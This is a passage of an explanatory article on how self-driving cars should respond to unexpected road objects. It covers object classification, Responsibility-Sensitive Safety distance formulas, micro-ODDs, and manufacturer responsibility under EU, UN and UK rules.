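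The manufacturer chooses the smallest relevant object, which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. This definition is partly circular, because a system with poor sensors could have a larger "smallest" object. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and could reject a test dummy the size of a ten-year-old for a car park that toddlers use. The duty to avoid all collisions also covers obstacles smaller than the dummy, but the tests may not show whether the car fulfils it. The duty is realistic at low speed, because a car with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s² stops from 30 km/h within 10 metres.

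### When the type changes the right response

For a mattress in the lane, avoiding occupied space is enough. For other objects it leads to the wrong behaviour.

| Object | What avoiding occupied space achieves | What the type adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mattress in the lane | The car stops or steers round it | Almost nothing |
| Drifting plastic bag | The car brakes needlessly | Permission to drive on |
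| Fire hose in use | The car may treat it as low enough to drive over | A reason to stop |
| Stopped school bus in the next lane | The car passes without touching it | A legal duty to wait |
| Ball rolling across the road | The car avoids the ball | A warning that a child may follow |

The Waymo vehicles in the school-bus recall broke the law by driving past buses, even though they didn't hit them. An occupancy grid would have correctly marked the space beside the bus as free. A car can also cross the fire hose, but doing so may cut off the water to a burning building. In Koopman and colleagues' example of the ball, the danger comes from someone the sensors have not yet detected.

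One solution is for the car to avoid every object by default and use an object's type only to adjust its response. The car becomes more cautious than the default when it recognises a school bus and less cautious when it recognises a plastic bag. If it mistakes a solid object for a bag, it loses the default protection. Waymo's collision with the utility pole happened in much this way, because the software had assigned the pole a low damage score. Developers should therefore require stronger evidence before the car drives through an object than before it stops for one.

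The consequences of a wrong label also vary. When electric scooters first appeared, most detection data sets contained no scooter riders, so networks would generally have classified them as pedestrians, according to Abrecht and colleagues. The car would then misjudge the riders' speed but still try not to hit them. Abrecht and colleagues note that classifying a person as road is far more dangerous than classifying a bus as a lorry, although a standard training method penalises both errors equally. Developers can correct this by giving the dangerous errors more weight.

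This design still needs a list, but only of the objects for which avoidance is not enough. Part of that list is easy to compile because traffic law sets out drivers' duties around school buses, emergency vehicles and police officers, and a new duty normally has a published start date. The law does not cover other connections, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road, or that a dog trailing a lead probably has an owner running after it. Developers have to learn these from experience. If they have missed one, the car can only apply its default of avoiding the object itself, so it will avoid the dog but may be going too fast to avoid the owner.

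### Micro-ODDs and the price of caution

Avoidance also requires enough distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping that distance. The rules are meant to ensure that no accidents would happen if everyone followed them. They are not meant to keep a car out of every accident, because a car on a multi-lane highway can be unable to escape another driver's mistake, and ruling this out would mean "staying in the parking lot".

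For a car following another, the minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time, during which it may still be accelerating at a. The rear car then brakes at no less than b_r, and the front car at no more than b_f. Koopman and colleagues found that the formula could miss a collision if the rear car has better brakes. It compares only the final positions, so the cars could touch during the braking and still come to rest, on paper, one behind the other. The researchers added a second condition for this case. (Intel, whose subsidiary Mobileye developed RSS, funded their work and employed one of them.)

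They calculated the following distance for two cars at 90 km/h and a reaction time of half a second. If the front car brakes at up to 1 g and the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more, the rear car has to stay 40 metres behind. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the distance rises to 695 metres. If the front car may brake harder than 1 g, the distance is 727 metres, which is what the formula gives for a front car that stops instantly, so a car on ice needs the same distance for a mattress.

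A car that always assumed the worst case would be safe but almost useless. At 90 km/h, a lane of cars 5 metres long can carry 2,000 cars an hour with gaps of 40 metres, but only about 120 with gaps of 727 metres. Koopman and colleagues doubt that other drivers would accept a kilometre between cars on a warm summer day.

They propose dividing the ODD into many micro-ODDs, each with its own strict bounds, for instance dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph. The developers prove that the car keeps a safe distance for the worst case inside each micro-ODD. While driving, the car estimates the conditions and selects the micro-ODD that fits. The uncertainty remains, but all of it now lies in that selection:

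P(the proof does not apply) = P(the actual conditions lie outside the selected micro-ODD)

The choice of micro-ODD can draw on prior expectations. A child is unlikely to run into the road in the middle of the night, somewhat more likely to if there are children nearby, and very likely to follow a ball into it. Freezing temperatures after rain can trigger a micro-ODD for ice before the car has detected any. If events force the car out of its entire ODD, it switches to a defensive mode and usually stops. Koopman and colleagues leave the full mathematics of these transitions to later work.

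Micro-ODDs can also specify which obstacles the developers expect, which brings back the closed list. A proof for a dry motorway that assumes only vehicles are present no longer holds if there is a mattress on the road. The proof would cover the mattress if it assumed only that the car can stop for anything solid at a certain distance, but this requires a lower speed or better sensors. The researchers give other examples of events that could break the assumptions, such as a boulder falling in front of the leading car and stopping it instantly, or a lorry spilling its cargo of slime eels.

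The method also allows developers to expand an ODD in a different way. Robotaxi companies often start with a small area and ordinary speeds, then add districts. Koopman and colleagues suggest starting with a very cautious vehicle, perhaps limited to 20 km/h, in a wide range of conditions, then adding micro-ODDs that allow higher speeds in common situations. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, the car needs about 5 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 23 metres from 50 km/h. But at 20 km/h a 10-kilometre trip takes 30 minutes instead of 12, and on a motorway a car this slow would be a hazard. The approach therefore seems best suited to town centres and campuses, where objects are most varied and people are used to slow traffic.

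### Who answers for an object the ODD omits

Under the EU regulation of 2022, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD, and the regulation's definition of an ODD repeats SAE International's wording about the absence of certain traffic characteristics. A manufacturer might therefore try to write "no lost loads" into its ODD description. The performance requirements do not expressly forbid this, but the manufacturer would gain little from it. The European Commission requires the system to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in the ODD, and it lists debris and lost loads among the obstacles that may suddenly appear. The system must also anticipate exits from the ODD, and it could hardly anticipate an exit caused by a load that has not yet fallen.

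The manufacturer has to generate test scenarios beyond the official ones to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, and the values it uses in them should not be limited to those already in databases. An approval authority may accept the remaining risk when the vehicle enters service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems takes a similar approach but is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. But in the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it is still a draft, and the parties have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will enter into force when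 that period ends, around the end of January 2027.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed criteria. A careful driver brakes for a mattress, so a manufacturer whose system did not would struggle to defend its safety case by arguing that the ODD excludes mattresses. How strictly authorities apply the standard will depend partly on later texts, and GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two further rounds of amendments.

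To pass the test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances intended for it. The government has to write safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For each approved vehicle, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that it continues to pass the test. In 2025 the government announced pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026, before full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027.

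Under all three texts, a developer can keep its vehicles away from places, times and weather in which an object is common, for example by avoiding the road past a timber yard. If its vehicles use that road, leaving planks out of the ODD description is unlikely to excuse a collision with one, because planks are foreseeable there and a careful driver would look out for them.

The duty is less clear for an object that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as a new type of vehicle that has just gone on sale. In-service monitoring soon removes this doubt, because once a fleet has recorded its first encounter with the object, the manufacturer can hardly call the next one unforeseeable.
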